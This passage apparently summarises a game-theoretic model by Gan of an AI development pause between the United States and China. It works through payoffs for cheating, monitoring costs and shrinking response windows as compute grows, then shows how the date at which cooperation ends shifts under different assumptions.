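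If both countries pause, the visible gap between their models stays the same, but they continue to add chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating after a year has four times as much compute as it had when the pause began, and catches up in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The agreement therefore becomes more fragile over time, even if both countries have kept it.

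### What deterring a breakout costs

Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. Each country values its survival at 1 and full control of the outcome at another 4. They split the 4 equally unless one gains a decisive lead. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

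If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1. A country that secretly advances and succeeds gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, while its rival gets 0.6. If the rival discovers this in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.

A country that cheats gets a payoff of 1 if it is discovered within the response window and 3.2 if it isn't, while cooperating gives it 2.5. It therefore does better by cheating unless the chance of discovery within the window is at least 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, because inspectors have less time to reach the same 32 percent. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than that.

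| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | None |

Cooperation is possible until month 18.9, when the window for responding falls below 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for inspections. Even before then, both countries may race instead of cooperating, because each will race if it expects the other to.

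### What would change the answer

Gan stresses that the calibration is illustrative. The follower's lag, its catch-up time and several other inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and no evidence supports the values of survival and control. Different assumptions move the date considerably:

| Change to the main example | Cooperation is possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
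| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises the value of staying in the agreement. With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement does not break down at month 31.8. After that point, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

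Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, so the model has no false alarms. If governments needed two months to rule out a mistake before restarting, the effect in the model would be the same as a two-month delay, and cooperation would end eight months sooner.

The model's monitoring cost also includes only resources, not the danger of exposing military secrets. If including that danger doubled the cost, there would be no agreement. Monitoring methods that protect secrets could therefore matter as much as cheaper inspectors.

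Gan's main example may be too optimistic about the United States and China. It assumes that the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. IFP estimates that American laboratories have 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, which implies a figure of about 6 percent if both sides use their chips equally well. In the closest case Gan calculates, cooperation lasts only until month 8.

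Deterrence also provides only limited safety in this model, because with a 32 percent chance of discovery, a country that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. A government that wanted to limit a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That monitoring would cost about 5.2, more than three times what each country gains from cooperating.

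The results also depend on the assumed risk of catastrophe. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, building AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses risks based on that figure, the leader at first considers racing so dangerous that it would not resume even after discovering a breakout, so its threat to resume does not deter the other country. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 25 percent risk, cooperation is worth less to both countries and ends almost immediately at the original monitoring cost.

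Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. Yet in the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day still reaches the most advanced AI after the leader, because the leader restarts on schedule and is much faster. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain little from cheating.

The dates are therefore not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it requires only that a cheater's compute keeps growing during the pause. Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than cooperation lasts in any of these examples. Gan suggests detection deadlines that get shorter over time, or an earlier planned restart. The countries could also stop adding chips, which in this model would keep the follower's catch-up time at 12 months. They would then have fewer chips for ordinary uses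 of AI, and inspectors would have to watch chip factories as well as data centres.
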